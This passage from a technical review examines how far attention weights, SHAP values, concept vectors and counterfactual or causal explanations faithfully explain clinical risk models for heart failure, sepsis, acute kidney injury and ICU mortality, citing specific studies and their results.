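Choi, Bahadori and colleagues (2016) designed *RETAIN*, a network that avoids most of these difficulties. They built it for records of doctor visits, where each visit is a list of codes for diagnoses, drugs and procedures. In the formulas below, x(j,k) is 1 if code k appears at visit j and 0 if it doesn't.

RETAIN first converts each visit into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers: v(j) = E x(j), where E is a table of trained weights with one column for each code. This step uses nothing from other visits, so the embeddings don't mix. Two recurrent networks then read the embeddings from the latest visit back to the earliest. One produces a single weight α(j) for each visit, and these weights add up to 1. The other produces a list β(j) of numbers between −1 and 1, one for each position in the embedding. The model combines them as

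c = Σⱼ α(j) × β(j) ⊙ v(j)

where ⊙ means multiplying position by position. A last set of weights, W, turns c into the risk score.

Every step after the two sets of weights is simple multiplication and addition, so the score splits exactly into one share for each code at each visit:

Contribution of code k at visit j = α(j) × W(β(j) ⊙ E(k)) × x(j,k)

Here E(k) is the column of E for that code. If the embedding is a single number, with α = 0.5, β = −0.4, E(k) = 2 and W = 1, the contribution is 0.5 × (−0.4 × 2) × 1 = −0.4. The visit has half of all the attention, but the code lowers the predicted risk, which a display of α alone would not show.

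Choi and colleagues used data from Sutter Health, a US health system, to predict heart failure from 18 months of medical codes for 3,884 patients who developed it and 28,903 who didn't. RETAIN is easier to interpret than an ordinary recurrent network, and its AUROC on this task was almost the same (0.8705 against 0.8706). Logistic regression reached 0.790.

They showed how much each code contributed for one patient, who had skin problems for some time, then heart-rhythm, valve and artery disease, and then heart failure. The skin codes contributed little, and the recent heart codes contributed a lot. The team described this as expected and did not ask outside doctors to assess it.

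When the team added two drugs for the rhythm disorder to the same patient's record, the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. The drugs contributed negatively, but the contributions of valve disease and the rhythm disorder at the last visit also shrank, although those codes had not changed. Both sets of weights depend on the whole record, so a new code can change every other code's contribution. Subtracting a code's contribution therefore doesn't give the prediction that RETAIN would make without that code. The contribution formula is gradient times input with the attention weights held fixed, so it is a saliency score.

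### Attention in intensive care

In *DeepSOFA*, Shickel, Loftus and colleagues (2019) fed nearly the same measurements that SOFA uses into a recurrent network that gives an hourly estimate of a patient's probability of dying in hospital. They trained it on one hospital's patients and tested it on another's. In Florida its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.79 for the published death rates for each SOFA score and 0.85 for the raw scores recalculated hourly.

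DeepSOFA assigns attention weights to the hours so far, and Shickel and colleagues displayed these weights for individual patients. For one survivor, the network put most weight on the fifth hour and kept it there for the remaining seven. The team then looked at the chart, saw that creatinine had fallen while urine output and consciousness had improved, and concluded that these changes appeared to have contributed to the prediction. They may be right, but they inferred these reasons from the chart. The weights marked only the hour, and the network's state at that hour also contained information from the four before it.

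Their other example is a 25-year-old woman with cystic fibrosis who died after 112 hours in intensive care. DeepSOFA put her risk of death at 50–80% while the ordinary score still gave 5%. Her chart shows the weight each hour received when it was the most recent, with darker bars for higher weights. The team linked changes in the weights at the beginning and end of her stay to changes in her measurements. But part of the early pattern arises because the weights must add up to 1. The first hour gets a weight of 1 because there are no other hours yet, while an even split over 100 hours would give each one 0.01.

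Kaji and colleagues applied attention to the measurements before the recurrent network mixed them across time. For each variable k, their model computes weights over up to 14 days, a(k) = softmax(W(k) x(k)), multiplies the measurements by them, and passes the results to the recurrent network. Each weight therefore applies to a measurement from a single time step, but the recurrent network has its own weights and can magnify a variable that received little attention. The softmax also covers the whole stay, so in a finished map the weight on day 2 depends partly on readings from later days.

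The team predicted sepsis, heart attacks and the use of vancomycin, an antibiotic. They defined sepsis as two signs of inflammation, such as a fast pulse and fever, plus a diagnosis code for infection, which is an older definition than Sepsis-3. For sepsis on the next day, the model had an AUROC of 0.876, a precision of 50% and a sensitivity of 57%.

A full map has 225 variables and 14 days, or 3,150 cells, and Kaji and colleagues acknowledged that clinicians would find such maps hard to read. In one septic patient's map, the most prominent variables in the days before sepsis were ceftriaxone, an antibiotic doctors give when they suspect an infection, and ranitidine, which protects against stomach ulcers. Doctors often give drugs like ranitidine to severely ill patients. They concluded that a model relying on such inputs "would simply reflect the clinician's previous assessments back at them".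 As with the urine-recording flag in DeepAKI, the map was most useful to the developers, who learned what was wrong with the model.

The team's reading of other variables was less secure, because attention weights don't show whether a rise or a fall in a variable mattered. The sepsis map gave high weight to the day's maximum diastolic blood pressure. The team suggested that a fall could signal septic shock and that a rise could reflect the fluids given to treat it. Because the high weight fits both explanations, a doctor can't use it to check the prediction.

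*Analysis of the Impact of Medical Features and Risk Prediction* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an AKI model that applies attention across a list of features. One network forecasts each patient's laboratory values and vital signs. A second processes 50 features, such as age, creatinine and diuretics, one after another and produces a state after each. It scores each state by its dot product with the last state. The weight for the 30th feature therefore applies to a state that also contains information from the first 29. The last state also goes straight to the output layers, so some information reaches the prediction without being weighted by attention.

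Using 48 hours of data, this model predicted AKI over the next five days with an AUROC of 0.858, compared with 0.778 for a recurrent network without attention. Urine output, which is part of the AKI definition, had the largest weight. The three drug classes with the largest weights were anti-inflammatory painkillers, drugs acting on the renin–angiotensin system (mostly for blood pressure) and lipid-lowering drugs.

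Here too, the attention weights didn't show whether a feature raised or lowered the predicted risk, so Chen and colleagues tried to infer it. They suggested that lipid-lowering drugs may help prevent AKI, citing earlier research and the fact that fewer than half (45%) of the patients who took them developed it. But only 30% of all patients in the dataset developed AKI, so patients on these drugs were more likely than average to develop it. They may have been sicker to begin with. A high attention weight can't show whether the drugs help, harm or are simply more common among sicker patients.

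Gandin, Scagnetto and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretability of time-series deep learning models*, reversed Kaji's method by making the weights add up to 1 across 48 variables at each hour, so a larger weight on one variable leaves less for the others. Their model uses the first ten hours of data on patients with cardiovascular disease to predict death within seven days. The team averaged each patient's weights over the hours and ranked the variables across all patients. Two drugs that raise blood pressure, norepinephrine and phenylephrine, came first, followed by creatinine and male sex.

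To test the ranking, the team compared the weights with the coefficients of a logistic regression and found a correlation of 0.61 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.76). The two models evidently favoured similar variables, but this is weak evidence about what the recurrent network used, because the regression is a separate model. As with DeepAKI, the network performed only slightly better than the regression (an AUROC of 0.790 against 0.779).

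Gandin and colleagues showed attention maps for two patients with heart failure. Blood oxygen had the highest weight in both. In the patient who survived, blood oxygen was low only in the first hour, while in the one who died it did not recover. The team could tell the cases apart because it had plotted the measurements below the weights.

| Model | Predicts | Data | Weights add up to 1 over | AUROC |
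|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shickel and colleagues | Death in hospital | 85,164 intensive-care stays, Florida and Boston | Hours so far | 0.90 |
| Kaji and colleagues | Sepsis the next day | 56,841 stays, Boston | Days, separately for each variable | 0.876 |
| Chen and colleagues | AKI within 1 to 6 days | Intensive-care stays, Boston | 50 features | 0.83–0.86 |
| Gandin and colleagues | Death within 7 days | 10,616 patients, Boston | 48 variables, separately for each hour | 0.790 |

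Only the result in the first row comes from a test at another hospital. Chen's team ran its model on 226 intensive-care patients in clinical practice, with an AUROC of about 0.79, but did not measure whether anyone found the weights useful. None of the four articles reports ratings from clinicians outside the team. The developers, some of them doctors, judged the weights themselves by comparing them with medical knowledge. Mesinovic and colleagues, who surveyed 89 publications, also found that the field has no common practice of validating explanations with clinicians or testing them quantitatively.

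### The case against

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show why a model made its prediction. They argued that weights that faithfully explain a prediction should agree with other measures of which inputs mattered. Changing the weights should also change the prediction, because otherwise two incompatible explanations would fit the same output equally well.

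They worked with text, so the attention weights applied to words instead of hours. Most of the tasks used film reviews, news and question answering, but two used discharge summaries from the Boston intensive-care database. In one, the model had to recognise whether a summary carried the code for diabetes, and in the other it had to tell chronic anaemia from acute. The summaries averaged around 2,000 words. The network read them in both directions, so its state at each word also included information from the words before and after it.

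To test the first premise, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient and by leaving out one word at a time (a form of occlusion). They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for no relation. For the two hospital tasks, τ between attention and gradients averaged 0.38 to 0.47, depending on the diagnosis. A τ of 0.4 means that two rankings agree on the order of 70% of word pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The averages for attention and leaving words out were nearly the same. Across all the tasks, gradients and leaving words out agreed with each other better than either did with attention.

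Replacing the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately raised the agreement between attention and gradients to 0.68 for diabetes and 0.81 for anaemia. This fits the suspicion that attention tracks importance poorly largely because the recurrent network mixes information across words, so each weight no longer belongs to a single word.

To test the second premise, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network and changed only its attention weights. Shuffling the weights at random often barely altered the output. For one negative film review, the typical change in predicted probability was 0.006. They also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction almost unchanged. The original weights for that review highlighted "waste", from "what a waste of time", while the new ones highlighted "was", and the prediction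 was 0.01 with both. They warned against building "just-so stories" on highlighted words, and the warning applies equally to the diastolic pressure in Kaji's sepsis map.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison of rankings convincing but objected to the second premise and to the way the experiments tested it. A network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so replacing them by hand for each text produces weights that a trained network might never use. An average film review has 179 words and the output is a single number, so many combinations of weights can be expected to give the same result. They also argued that attention provides one possible explanation of a prediction, and that finding another doesn't make it wrong.

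"Attention is not not Explanation" proposed four tests of whether attention weights can explain a model's predictions. The simplest was to give every word the same weight and retrain the model. This made almost no difference on two news tasks, which were then set aside because the weights can't explain much if the model doesn't need attention. Performance fell on the hospital notes, so they are a fairer test of whether attention explains predictions.

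In the second test, they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting values. For some texts, the attention weights varied a lot between networks, especially for patients without the code in the diabetes task. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this to mean that the very different weights in the earlier experiments were less remarkable than they had seemed. The variation is a problem for hospitals because two equally good copies of a model could highlight different parts of the same patient's record.

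The third test transplanted the weights into a simpler network that sees each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should be of no use there. In the fourth, they trained a complete rival network to make similar predictions with attention weights as different as possible from the original's, and then transplanted the rival's weights too. These are the results for the hospital notes, as F1 scores, which combine precision and sensitivity on a scale from 0 to 1:

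| Network | Attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | Learned | 0.775 | 0.938 |
| Recurrent | All equal | 0.706 | 0.899 |
| Word by word | All equal | 0.404 | 0.873 |
| Word by word | Learned by this network | 0.699 | 0.920 |
| Word by word | From the recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 |
| Word by word | From the rival | 0.503 | 0.932 |

The diabetes results support the reply. The recurrent network's weights raised the simple network's score from 0.404 to 0.753, while the rival's weights raised it only to 0.503, so the original weights had captured something about which words matter. For anaemia, the rival's weights worked as well as the original ones. A doctor reading an anaemia note could therefore see either of two sets of highlights, and this test gives no basis for choosing between them.

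### What each side means by an explanation

Jain and Wallace are right if an explanation must be faithful, meaning that it identifies what drove this model's prediction for this text, and their opponents are right if the weights only need to carry real information about which words are useful for the task. The transplant test measures that usefulness. A simple network does better on discharge summaries when it is given the recurrent network's attention weights, but this doesn't establish that the recurrent network relied on the words in the way the weights suggest.

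An alert shown to a nurse with the words "the risk is high because of these readings" makes the stronger claim, while a display labelled "readings worth checking" would need only the weaker one. Most of the clinical articles make the stronger claim. Shickel's team, for example, wrote that its attention mechanism lets clinicians understand why the network makes its predictions.

It is uncertain how far the experiments apply to hourly measurements, because both teams tested text, and a discharge summary describes a stay that is already over. The results are most relevant to DeepSOFA and Chen's AKI model, which, like the text models, put weights on recurrent states. RETAIN is closer to the word-by-word network, where attention and gradients agreed fairly well.

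*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) makes a more practical argument. It points out that the main studies in the dispute, including one by Serrano and Smith from 2019, all tested whether attention weights faithfully represent each word's responsibility for a prediction. Saliency methods exist for exactly that purpose. A hospital developer would find it hard to justify using attention instead, because any network with attention also has gradients, from which saliency can be computed. The choice then depends on which method does better in direct comparisons, which the section on faithfulness covers.

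Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, studied whether seeing attention increased people's trust in the model and their reliance on it. They looked only at tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance, and concluded that even then it was not suitable as an explanation. Increasing trust is a different standard from faithfulness, since a faithful explanation of a bad model ought to reduce trust. With so many standards in use, it is understandable that the survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) considered the debate unlikely to end soon.

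Yadav and Subbian (2025), in *Failure Modes of Time Series Interpretability Algorithms for Critical Care Applications*, argue that common interpretability methods have particular difficulty when a model has to update its predictions as a patient's condition changes. A developer who follows the advice to switch from attention to saliency because of the 2019 experiments therefore can't assume that a standard saliency map will be reliable in intensive care.

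Developers still present attention much as they did before the dispute. *Early Prediction and Prognosis in Acute Kidney Injury Using a Biomarker-Aware Transformer* describes an AKI model that is a transformer, a type built largely from attention layers. The paper treats the attention weights as showing which earlier events the model relied on most, and illustrates them with one patient, a 62-year-old man with 475 recorded events over 13 days in hospital. When the model tracked his bicarbonate, the highest weights at first went to earlier results for bicarbonate, chloride and the anion gap. This pattern is physiologically plausible, but some of it may simply reflect how laboratories calculate the anion gap, which is from sodium, chloride and bicarbonate.

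## Shapley values, clinical concepts and counterfactual cases

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) is the most common explanation method for published AKI models. It divides a prediction among the input variables and works with any model, including tree ensembles, which have neither attention weights nor gradients. Concept-based and counterfactual methods are rarer. Concept-based methods search a neural network for patterns that doctors have a name for, such as infection. Counterfactual methods search for changes to the patient's record that would have changed the prediction.

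### Dividing a prediction among variables

SHAP takes its rule from game theory. In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally. In SHAP the players are the variables and the winnings are the predicted risk. If v(S) is the risk when the model knows only the variables in a set S, the Shapley value of variable i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)]

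Here n is the number of variables, |S| is the number in S, and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The first bracket is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the variables in S come before i. The second is the change in risk from adding i to the variables in S. SHAP therefore amounts to adding the variables one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging the change that each one makes.

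Suppose that a model gives an invented patient a 0.10 risk of AKI when it knows nothing about the kidneys. The risk is 0.50 if the model knows the patient's creatinine, 0.50 if it knows the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), and still 0.50 if it knows both. There are only two orders:

| Order | Creatinine adds | eGFR adds |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine first | 0.40 | 0 |
| eGFR first | 0 | 0.40 |
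| Average (Shapley value) | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The two values add up to 0.40, the full difference between this patient's risk and the baseline. Occlusion would do worse, giving both variables zero because hiding either one leaves the other. But laboratories calculate eGFR from creatinine, so SHAP has split the contribution of one cause between two variables. If lactate adds a further 0.30 in every order, a SHAP chart will rank lactate first, although poor kidney function contributed more. The more versions of creatinine a developer includes, the lower each one ranks. With three interchangeable versions, each would get 0.13.

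Developers can avoid this by adding up the SHAP values of related variables and showing a single bar for kidney function. SHAP doesn't group variables itself, so developers have to decide which ones belong together.

Most models need a value for every input, so SHAP has to fill in the eGFR to estimate what a model would predict from creatinine alone. Interventional SHAP takes the eGFR from other patients, whatever their creatinine. It can therefore pair a very high creatinine with a normal eGFR, producing a patient who can't exist. Conditional SHAP takes the eGFR from patients with a similar creatinine, which keeps the record realistic but can credit a variable that the model never uses. If the model uses only creatinine, the eGFR still indicates roughly what the creatinine is, so conditional SHAP again gives each variable 0.20. Interventional SHAP gives creatinine 0.40 and eGFR zero. A doctor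 can't tell which of these situations a chart reflects unless the developer states which version of SHAP it uses.

The formula also takes a lot of computation. The 33 variables in the Danish data form about 8.6 billion sets, and dividing the variables into hours would produce many more. KernelSHAP estimates the values from a sample of sets, while TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to calculate them efficiently. DeepAKI uses expected gradients, another approximation for neural networks, which is presumably why Shi and colleagues list DeepAKI under SHAP.

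### A day reduced to single numbers

SHAP can score every hourly measurement a model uses, but most AKI models don't use them. Only about a third of the 47 studies that Shi and colleagues reviewed included time-series features, such as a trend in creatinine or urine output. The others reduced each variable to one or a few numbers, so SHAP can only divide the prediction among those numbers.

*Explainable Machine Learning Model for Predicting Persistent Sepsis-Associated Acute Kidney Injury* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that predicts which patients with sepsis will have AKI that lasts more than 48 hours. The team developed it on 17,928 intensive-care patients in Boston, using 58 features from the first day, such as the highest heart rate, the lowest mean blood pressure and the highest lactate.

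Maximum heart rate is the same for a patient whose pulse reached 130 on arrival and then settled as for one whose pulse climbed to 130 in the last hour of the day. The model can't tell them apart by pulse, so the credit assigned to "maximum heart rate" doesn't reflect whether a patient was improving or getting worse. The fastest pulse and the lowest blood pressure may also come from different hours, so a chart that lists both doesn't show that the patient was ever in shock. Jiang and colleagues kept some information about direction by including 24-hour changes in creatinine and lactate.

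The choice of summary also affects how readers can interpret SHAP values. A low platelet count is a sign of organ failure in sepsis, and a low blood pH is a sign of acidosis, but the team used the highest value of each. A patient whose pH fell to 7.1 and recovered to 7.4 would enter the model as 7.4. Readers could then learn little from a small SHAP value for pH about whether acidosis matters.

To limit duplication, the team dropped the feature less relevant to the outcome from each pair with a correlation above 0.6. It then used the SHAP ranking to cut the 58 features to 12. These include AKI stage, change in creatinine and urine output. The stage is defined by the other two, so SHAP still splits the credit for kidney information among at least three features.

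Dialysis and similar kidney replacement therapy were also among the final 12 inputs. The team counted patients who started this treatment within 48 hours of developing AKI as having persistent AKI, so for some of them the treatment is both an input and part of the outcome. A high SHAP value for the treatment may partly reflect this definition.

The model predicted well, with an AUROC of 0.870 on held-out Boston patients and 0.852 in a prospective group of only 45 patients at a Chinese hospital. In that second group, a urine test for the protein CCL14 reached 0.821. Jiang and colleagues also built a web calculator, but their methods did not include having clinicians rate the explanations.

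### What developers use

Sorted by method, the 47 AKI studies that Shi and colleagues reviewed give a more modest picture than the headline count of 33 with an explanation:

| Method | Studies |
|---|---|
| SHAP (in one study, alongside LIME and iBreakDown) | 17 |
| Rankings of variable importance | 11 |
| A simple score, a tree structure or charts of the output | 3 |
| iBreakDown alone | 1 |
| Attention weights | 1 |
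| None reported | 14 |

LIME fits a simple model to random variations of one patient's record. iBreakDown adds variables in a chosen order and looks for interactions between them. Rankings of variable importance mostly describe a model's behaviour across patients, so only the 19 studies that used SHAP, iBreakDown or attention had a method that can explain an individual patient's prediction. None of the 47 studies is listed as using concepts or counterfactuals.

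The 14 studies that reported no explanation method include some of the easiest models to understand. Four used logistic regression alone, and three of those presented it as a nomogram, a chart on which a doctor adds up points by hand. The tally counts a complicated model with a SHAP chart as interpretable but excludes a nomogram, even though a nomogram shows the entire calculation. It therefore measures how often researchers add an explanation method, not how many models a doctor could understand.

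Few of the studies turned their rankings into something a clinician could use, such as a dashboard, and most didn't address user testing.

Sepsis research relies on similar methods. *Explainable AI Advances Sepsis Prediction in ICUs* summarises a review of 43 intensive-care studies, which typically applied an explanation method to the output of random forests, XGBoost, neural networks or ensembles. *Explainable AI in Sepsis Prediction Faces Biomarker Gap*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Papapanagiotou, Karalis, Kokkoris and colleagues, reports that the use of explanations is growing, and that the models depend mostly on readily available variables and much less on biomarkers specific to sepsis. SHAP can't correct for this because it only scores variables that are already in the model.

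*Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values* (2026) showed interventional SHAP values to 15 nurses and 15 providers (a US term for doctors and others who diagnose and prescribe). Each completed eight structured assessments, which measured whether they understood the values and how useful they found them. This is much more than most developers have done, and according to the title, the SHAP values made the tool easier to interpret.

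### Finding a clinical concept inside a network

Doctors usually think about concepts such as infection, dehydration or kidney damage from a drug, rather than single measurements. Each concept shows up in several measurements at once. In *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020) tried to find such concepts inside an AKI model. They adapted Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), an image-recognition method that can test, for example, whether a network relies on stripes to recognise a zebra.

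The team from Google and DeepMind used a three-layer recurrent network with the same design as DeepMind's earlier AKI model. They trained and tested it on 47,296 adults from the Boston intensive-care database. Each hour of a patient's record had 70,770 possible features, most of them empty. The network predicted AKI within 48 hours with an AUROC of 0.798 and an AUPRC of 0.491.

They built a concept vector in four steps:

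1. Choose patients whose records show the concept during some window of time, such as the 24 hours before AKI, and similar patients whose records don't.
2. Run both groups through the trained network and save each layer's activations for every hour.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two groups apart from one layer's activations. The direction that best separates them is the concept activation vector, v.
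4. Shuffle the group labels 1,000 times and check that the real classifier does significantly better than the shuffled ones. If it does, the layer encodes the concept.

The team matched the groups on features such as age, length of stay and death in hospital, because otherwise the vector might separate older patients from younger ones. They also compared three ways to represent a trajectory: its last hour, all the hours in the window, and the difference between the last hour and the first. Using all the hours generalized best to other parts of a patient's stay.

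With the vector in hand, they calculated two scores for each hour. Presence measures whether the network's activations, a(t), have moved in the direction of the concept over the last d hours:

Presence(t) = [a(t) − a(t − d)] · v ÷ length of [a(t) − a(t − d)]

The dot stands for the dot product, as in attention scores. Presence runs from −1 to 1. Influence measures whether moving further in that direction would raise the predicted risk:

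Influence(t) = (slopes of the risk with respect to a(t)) · v

Here are two invented patients in a layer with only two neurons, where the vector for infection is (0.6, 0.8):

| Patient | Change in activations | Slopes of the risk | Presence | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (0.08, −0.06) | 1 | 0 |
| B | (4, −3) | (0.06, 0.08) | 0 | 0.10 |

The network detects a pattern that looks exactly like infection in patient A, but this does not affect the predicted risk of AKI at that moment. In patient B, it detects no move towards infection, but such a move would raise the predicted risk. A display that showed only whether the infection pattern was present would mislead patient A's doctor about the reason for an alert.

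Mincu and colleagues first tried the method on 10,000 artificial time series with two known concepts, each of which determined a different label. Presence rose sharply when a concept appeared, and only the concept that determined a label had an influence on that label. But the artificial data were very simple, a clean wave added to random noise, so this result is the minimum that a working method should achieve.

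They then tested four concepts on the hospital data:

| Concept | Patients with the concept | Comparison patients | Did the network encode it? | Influence on predicted AKI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKI | Normal kidneys, then stage 2 AKI | No AKI | Yes, clearly | Always positive |
| Nephrotoxicity | An anti-inflammatory painkiller (NSAID), then AKI | AKI without an earlier NSAID | Yes, less clearly | Small and uneven |
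| Antibiotics | One of 18 antimicrobials, then AKI | AKI without them | Yes, with 61–65% accuracy | Some |
| Sex | Women with AKI | Men with AKI | Not detected | – |

The AKI concept was deliberately circular. A network trained to predict AKI should contain a direction for AKI, so failure to find one would have counted against the method. In one patient, the concept's presence began to rise about 48 hours before stage 2 AKI, roughly in step with the predicted risk.

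The nephrotoxicity result is much weaker. NSAIDs can damage the kidneys, and both groups went on to develop AKI, so the vector should capture what is distinctive about AKI after these drugs. Presence was slightly higher just before AKI than when patients received the drug, but it was about as high in comparison patients who were close to AKI, so the vector may partly reflect approaching AKI of any cause. The records also don't show whether the drug caused the injury, and Mincu and colleagues wanted clinicians to determine that in later work.

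The antibiotics concept was a proxy for sepsis, another cause of AKI. The classifiers were right in 61% to 65% of cases, depending on the layer. This was significantly better than chance, but it shows that a concept can pass the test even when it is only weakly detectable. In an example patient, the concept's presence rose close to the AKI and not when the antibiotics were given, which suggests that the vector wasn't just detecting the prescription.

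The team tested for sex because DeepMind's earlier model had performed worse for women. Sex wasn't an input to the new network, but the network might have inferred it from other measurements. No classifier could reliably separate women from men, and the network performed about equally well for both. Mincu and colleagues cautioned that this doesn't prove the network didn't use sex, since they may have chosen the wrong time window or too varied a group of patients. A hospital could still use the same test to look for reliance on something that isn't an input, which a saliency map can't do.

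### Concepts compared with occlusion and gradients

Mincu and colleagues also ranked the individual features by occlusion and by gradients. The two top-15 lists shared only blood urea nitrogen and creatinine, which reflect kidney function but don't suggest what is harming it. The top feature by occlusion was a warming blanket, followed by two entries about nitric oxide, a gas for patients with severe lung problems. The top feature by gradients was a vitamin supplement for kidney patients. Several other entries concerned dialysis. So many of the features record what staff had already done for very ill patients.

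For the antibiotics patient, the two methods disagreed again. At the time of treatment, occlusion's top ten included urine output, potassium chloride and an entry for a neonatal syringe, although every patient in the study was an adult. The gradient method's top ten included a sedative and a laxative, but also three entries that could point to an infection: the antibiotic vancomycin, heart rate and breathing rate. A doctor could read "infection" into this list by picking out those three.

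A concept score spares the doctor that guesswork, but someone has to choose the concept beforehand, so the method can't reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for. Mincu and colleagues also warned of confirmation bias, because a developer could keep adjusting the patient groups until the expected concept appeared. They suggested using concepts alongside feature rankings, not instead of them, for example to see which measurements lie behind a rise in the infection score. Their comparison is also limited because nobody had thoroughly studied how gradients and occlusion behave with so many sparse features, some yes-or-no and others numerical.

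A clinician assessed the concepts and the hospital results, but the team didn't test whether doctors could use them. Concepts such as dehydration would suit such a test, because doctors can treat dehydration.

### What would have changed the prediction

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the record that would have changed the prediction. For example, it might say that the model would not have raised an alert if the patient's lactate had been 1.5 instead of 3. Readers don't need to understand baselines or Shapley values, because the explanation doesn't divide credit among the inputs. But there are usually many possible changes, and a computer can easily find some that make no medical sense.

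*Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (2026) provides good examples. Its model summarises each variable by its minimum, maximum, median and standard deviation, and it builds counterfactuals step by step. For one patient, with a predicted probability of sepsis of 0.9998, the first five of six steps were:

| Change to the record | Probability of sepsis afterwards |
|---|---|
| Lowest temperature from 37.6 to 31.3 °C | 0.999 |
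| Hospital admission time from −253.6 to 8.0 | 0.994 |
| Lowest blood pH from 7.40 to 7.27 | 0.973 |
| Standard deviation of exhaled carbon dioxide from 3.0 to 8.2 | 0.912 |
| Median share of oxygen in the air supply from 0.40 to 1.01 | 0.751 |

Nobody can change when a patient was admitted, and air can't be 101% oxygen. The other steps would make the patient dangerously cold and acidotic, yet the model's predicted risk of sepsis would fall. The counterfactual is absurd as treatment advice, but it is valuable to a developer, who would want to know why hypothermia and acidosis lowered the predicted risk.

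For a second patient, lowering only the standard deviation of exhaled carbon dioxide, from 5.8 to 0.25, raised the predicted probability of sepsis from 0.44 to 0.87. A doctor would struggle to use this, since a low standard deviation could come from steady breathing or from having very few readings.

### Causes of a prediction in sepsis records

In November 2026, King's College London announced a method that considers only plausible changes, in *New AI approach could cut sepsis death and drive efficiency in A&E*. Yaacov, Blake and Chockler (2026) describe the method in *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions*. They distinguish it from ordinary counterfactual explanation, but it also works by finding changes that would alter a prediction.

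Their main argument is that ordinary counterfactuals can miss a cause when a second cause would have produced the same outcome. In one example, a patient dies of an allergic reaction to a blood transfusion. Without the reaction, the patient would still have died from high potassium caused by the same transfusion, so a simple counterfactual test would not count the reaction as a cause. The example of creatinine and eGFR is similar, because changing either one alone leaves the risk at 0.50.

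Yaacov and colleagues therefore use a theory called actual causality, which Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed. A set of events is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

1. The events and the outcome both happened.
2. Changing the events would change the outcome, possibly while holding certain other events as they actually were.
3. No smaller part of the set would be enough.

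In the transfusion example, the investigator holds fixed the fact that high potassium did not kill this patient. Removing the reaction then prevents the death, so the reaction counts as a cause. Each event gets a degree of responsibility, which is 1 divided by the smallest number of events that have to be changed or held fixed. An event that would change the outcome by itself has a responsibility of 1. If two events have to change together, each has a responsibility of 1/2.

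Their program, AC4PM, applies this to a trace, the ordered list of things that happened to a patient. A recurrent network trained on past traces generates 100 more that resemble the patient's. The program searches these and the training traces for ones where the model predicts a different outcome. In each one, it finds the shortest opening section after which the new prediction is certain among the traces it has. The events in that section that differ from the patient's are a candidate cause if no smaller set is enough to change the prediction. Because the traces are real or come from a network trained on real ones, the program is much less likely to propose an impossible value, such as air with 101% oxygen.

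The program simplifies the theory by never holding other events fixed. Yaacov and colleagues explain that holding them fixed could create impossible traces. But the transfusion example depends on that step, so it seems the program could attribute the outcome to the allergic reaction only if its collection included a similar patient who had neither complication.

They tested AC4PM on 22 datasets, mostly from outside medicine, and compared it with LIME and SHAP. Three of the datasets contain the same 782 sepsis cases with different outcomes to predict, each with a neural network and with XGBoost. The researchers explained ten correct predictions per dataset and repeated each explanation ten times. Stability, on a scale where 1 is best, shows how similar the repeated explanations were, and length is the share of the patient's events needed to reproduce the prediction:

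| Sepsis outcome and model | Stability, AC4PM | Stability, SHAP | Length, AC4PM | Length, SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, neural network | 0.77 | 0.90 | 23% | 7% |
| 1, XGBoost | 0.86 | 1.00 | 12% | 9% |
| 2, neural network | 0.91 | 1.00 | 22% | 7% |
| 2, XGBoost | 0.86 | 1.00 | 22% | 7% |
| 4, neural network | 0.89 | 0.78 | 26% | 37% |
| 4, XGBoost | 0.80 | 0.98 | 17% | 13% |

Yaacov and colleagues conclude that AC4PM's explanations are generally more stable and concise than those of the other two methods. On the sepsis records, however, SHAP's explanations were more stable in five of the six comparisons and shorter in five. AC4PM was faster in all six. It could also handle large datasets on which SHAP ran out of memory, which happened with 12 of the 22. Neither stability nor length shows whether an explanation is correct, and the team leaves comparison with known correct explanations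 to future work.

Some of the sepsis models also performed poorly. Outcome 1 occurred in 15% of cases, so a model that always predicted "no" would have been right about 85% of the time, assuming a similar mix among the test patients. The neural network was right 73% of the time and XGBoost 77%. XGBoost also did worse than this baseline for outcome 4.

The traces contain only the names of events and their order. They can show that staff did a blood test but not its result, so a doctor couldn't learn from AC4PM whether a high lactate had affected the prediction. The authors plan to add test results.

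King's College London presented the work as explaining which causes led to a patient's death, in the hope that hospital managers could make targeted changes. The paper explains only which events led a model to make its prediction. It numbers the sepsis outcomes but doesn't define them or identify any as death. No clinicians or hospital managers took part in the evaluation.

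## Faithfulness: does the explanation report what the model used

An explanation is faithful if it reports what drove the model's output. If a sepsis model relies on antibiotic orders but its explanation lists fever and lactate instead, the explanation is unfaithful, even if it looks sensible to a doctor.

Nobody can check faithfulness directly, because nobody knows in advance which cells of the record a large network used. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2021) point out a further difficulty in *Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks*: the result also depends on how well the network has learned its task. If an explanation highlights the wrong measurements, the network may really be using the wrong measurements. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests:

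| Test | What researchers do | What a bad result shows | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Replace the highest-scoring cells and run the model again | The model didn't need those cells, or others made up for them | Whether the output moved only because the altered record was strange |
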